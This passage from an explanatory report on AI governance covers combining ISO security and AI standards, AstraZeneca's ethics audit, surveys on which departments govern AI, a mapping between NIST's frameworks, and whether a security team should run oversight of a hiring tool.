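NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting at which more than 400 people discussed misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST plans to update its incident guidelines and clarify the roles of model developers, deployers and users. Until it does, the employer's contract with its model supplier should state who investigates when rankings change overnight and how quickly the supplier must reply.

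### What the company can share, and what it can't

The company can use the same document control, staff training, internal audit and management review for both ISO standards. Advisera also recommends a single procedure for correcting failures. A supplier questionnaire that already covers encryption and access can also cover where the training data came from and how the supplier reduces bias. The acceptable-use policy can ban using an AI system outside its stated purpose and apply the usual disciplinary procedure to anyone who does. Sigman adds that a company can schedule its certification audits together, since both certificates follow the same cycle.

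A shared process still needs people with different expertise. An internal auditor from the security team can confirm that staff updated the impact assessment, but may not notice that it leaves out people with career breaks. All staff can take the same basic course, but recruiters also need to practise disagreeing with the tool's rankings.

Three kinds of work have to stay separate:

- **Impact assessment.** This starts with the people the tool affects, so a security risk assessment can't replace it.
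- **Fairness tests.** These need data on groups of applicants, an agreed definition of fairness and some knowledge of statistics. A penetration tester can do excellent work without any of them.
- **Consultation with affected people.** The company might pay a dozen past applicants, some of them rejected or disabled, to discuss what would count as unfair treatment and how they would want to challenge it. Security staff seldom consult outsiders in this way, partly because they keep their threat models secret.

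Consultants often promise that a combined programme will save money. Advisera, which sells help with both standards, claims that joint audits can reduce "audit fatigue" but gives no figures. Sigman's employer also has a commercial interest, because it sells the audits. Any percentage saving in a consultant's proposal is a seller's estimate, so the company should ask which tasks it covers and which clients' results it is based on. The saving will probably be largest in paperwork and audit visits. Fairness tests and consultation add costs whether or not the programmes are combined.

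### What AstraZeneca's audit cost and found

AstraZeneca, with more than 76,000 employees, published its principles for data and AI in November 2020 and then took company-wide steps to apply them. It wrote an online guide for project teams and a compliance document that broke each principle into more specific commitments. It created an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses. Finally, it hired an outside firm to audit how well it was following its principles.

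Mökander and Floridi observed the work for 12 months and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca took more than six months to write the principles and another year to spread them through the business. Some staff still hadn't heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived. About four full-time employees coordinated the work during 2020 and 2021. The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, a little over one person's working year.

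The auditors reviewed the company's overall arrangements and a selection of projects through interviews and documents, but didn't test any models. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". The audit could establish whether teams followed good procedures, but not whether a particular system treated patients fairly. The hiring company would need its bias audit and red team in addition to this kind of review.

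The auditors also couldn't fully see how suppliers had trained the systems that AstraZeneca bought. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company has stricter rules for its own systems than for purchased ones, managers may hand risky projects to suppliers. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing purchasing process. The employer likewise can't inspect the training data behind its rented language model, so it has to rely on testing the finished tool and on what the supplier agrees to disclose.

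Even before it began, the audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures, although several interviewees worried that preparing for it was taking too much attention. During the audit, open questions worked better than a yes-or-no checklist. In the most productive meetings, auditors and AstraZeneca's specialists discussed how to measure a property such as fairness.

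The study is good evidence of what such a programme costs and the obstacles it faces. It offers little evidence of benefits, because Mökander and Floridi didn't measure whether any AI system became safer or fairer. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the paper discloses.

### Which departments run AI governance?

Survey results differ, largely because the surveys cover different people and different questions. Fuelle and Sentinella (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, analysed IAPP's spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people. Of these, 77 per cent said their organisation was working on AI governance. Half of the people doing this work typically belonged to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. More than half of respondents expected privacy, IT, security, and legal and compliance teams to gain extra duties. Fuelle and Sentinella found no clear best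 practice for where in an organisation to put the work.

IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) drew on a survey of more than 600 people between April and June 2025. According to a vendor's summary, Captain Compliance's *IAPP’s 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*, 81 per cent of organisations included privacy in a wider governance framework, while 68 per cent included AI governance and the same share included cybersecurity.

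By May 2026, AdExchanger had reported IAPP research in which 67 per cent of companies gave the privacy department primary responsibility for AI governance. Casovan acknowledged in the interview that IAPP surveys privacy professionals, which "introduces a little bias", so the true share across all companies is probably lower.

In Schellman's survey, published in August 2026, the chief information officer or head of IT decides on buying and adopting AI at 42 per cent of organisations, a chief data or AI officer at 16 per cent, and the chief executive at 10 per cent. This is compatible with IAPP's result, since the IT department can choose a tool and leave the privacy department to govern it. Only 54 per cent of organisations regularly report on AI governance to their board, and 36 per cent of boards regularly discuss the risks of other companies' AI.

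These figures don't establish which arrangement works best. Fuelle and Sentinella suggest that companies have fewer problems once they appoint senior managers for AI governance, but large companies with generous budgets can more easily afford both the managers and the precautions. In the same survey, respondents' most common obstacle to reporting on AI governance was a lack of tangible metrics, named by 61 per cent. The employer's requirements table supplies some of these metrics, whichever department keeps it.

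### Using NIST's frameworks as a common map

Staff from security, law and recruitment will describe the same task in different words. NIST's two voluntary frameworks can give them a shared outline. The AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Cybersecurity Framework has six: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A rough match for the hiring tool would be:

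| Step in the programme | AI Risk Management Framework | Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Govern | Identify |
| Classification and impact assessment | Map | Identify, but only for security risks |
| Roles and thresholds | Govern | Govern |
| Tests before release | Measure | Identify, for security weaknesses |
| Release decision and controls | Manage | Protect |
| Monitoring | Measure and manage | Detect |
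| Incident handling | Manage | Respond and recover |

The match is useful mainly for finding gaps. The security team may fill in the whole right-hand column and believe the programme is complete when nobody has done the impact assessment or the fairness tests. The AI framework also recommends that people who didn't build the system help assess it, which supports using separate testers. Neither framework sets an acceptable selection ratio, so the committee still has to choose one.

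KPMG says NIST intends the two frameworks to work with its draft Cyber AI Profile. When NIST released the draft, it said the finished profile will include links to the AI Risk Management Framework. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft also ranks its recommended security outcomes as high, moderate or foundational priorities. This ranking can help a company decide where to begin.

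An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI framework, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The diagram published with the announcement keeps the four functions, so a mapping between functions should still work, though a more detailed one may not. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions haven't changed for now, so a company can keep the term "AI" in its own policies.

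### Should the security team be in charge?

A company that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can set up the programme most quickly by giving all of it to the head of information security. The main objection is that security staff will focus too narrowly on attacks and checklists. They look for intruders, so they could miss a system that ranks applicants unfairly without being attacked. They may also mark a bias test as completed without checking whether it included enough applicants to detect bias.

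AstraZeneca's experience gives this objection some support. One employee told Mökander and Floridi that colleagues with years of experience in data protection heard "AI ethics" and immediately thought of privacy breaches. Staff in the commercial division tended to see risk in financial or contractual terms, while researchers who worked with patients thought of risks to patients. People tend to notice the risks they have learned to look for at work, so a privacy or legal department would miss some risks too.

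Security teams have working processes and the authority to use them. They know which systems the company runs, approve changes, and have someone on call at night. If a hiring tool starts rejecting every applicant from one city, the security team can disconnect it within minutes, while an ethics committee may not meet until next month. Mökander and Floridi found that ethics audits seem to work best within a company's existing procedures, because managers are likely to see a duplicate process as unnecessary.

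The security team should run the shared processes, such as the inventory, logs, change approvals and incident line, while other people set fairness thresholds, run fairness tests and consult applicants. The head of testing should be able to stop a release without the head of security's agreement. These recommendations are based more on judgement than on evidence, because none of the surveys compares how applicants or customers fare under different arrangements.

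The company can check its own records for signs of narrowing. After a year, the internal auditor should list every delayed or changed release and the reason. If security findings delayed nine releases and fairness findings delayed none, the tools may have been fair, but the auditor should still check whether the fairness tests took place, how many applicants they covered and who read the results.
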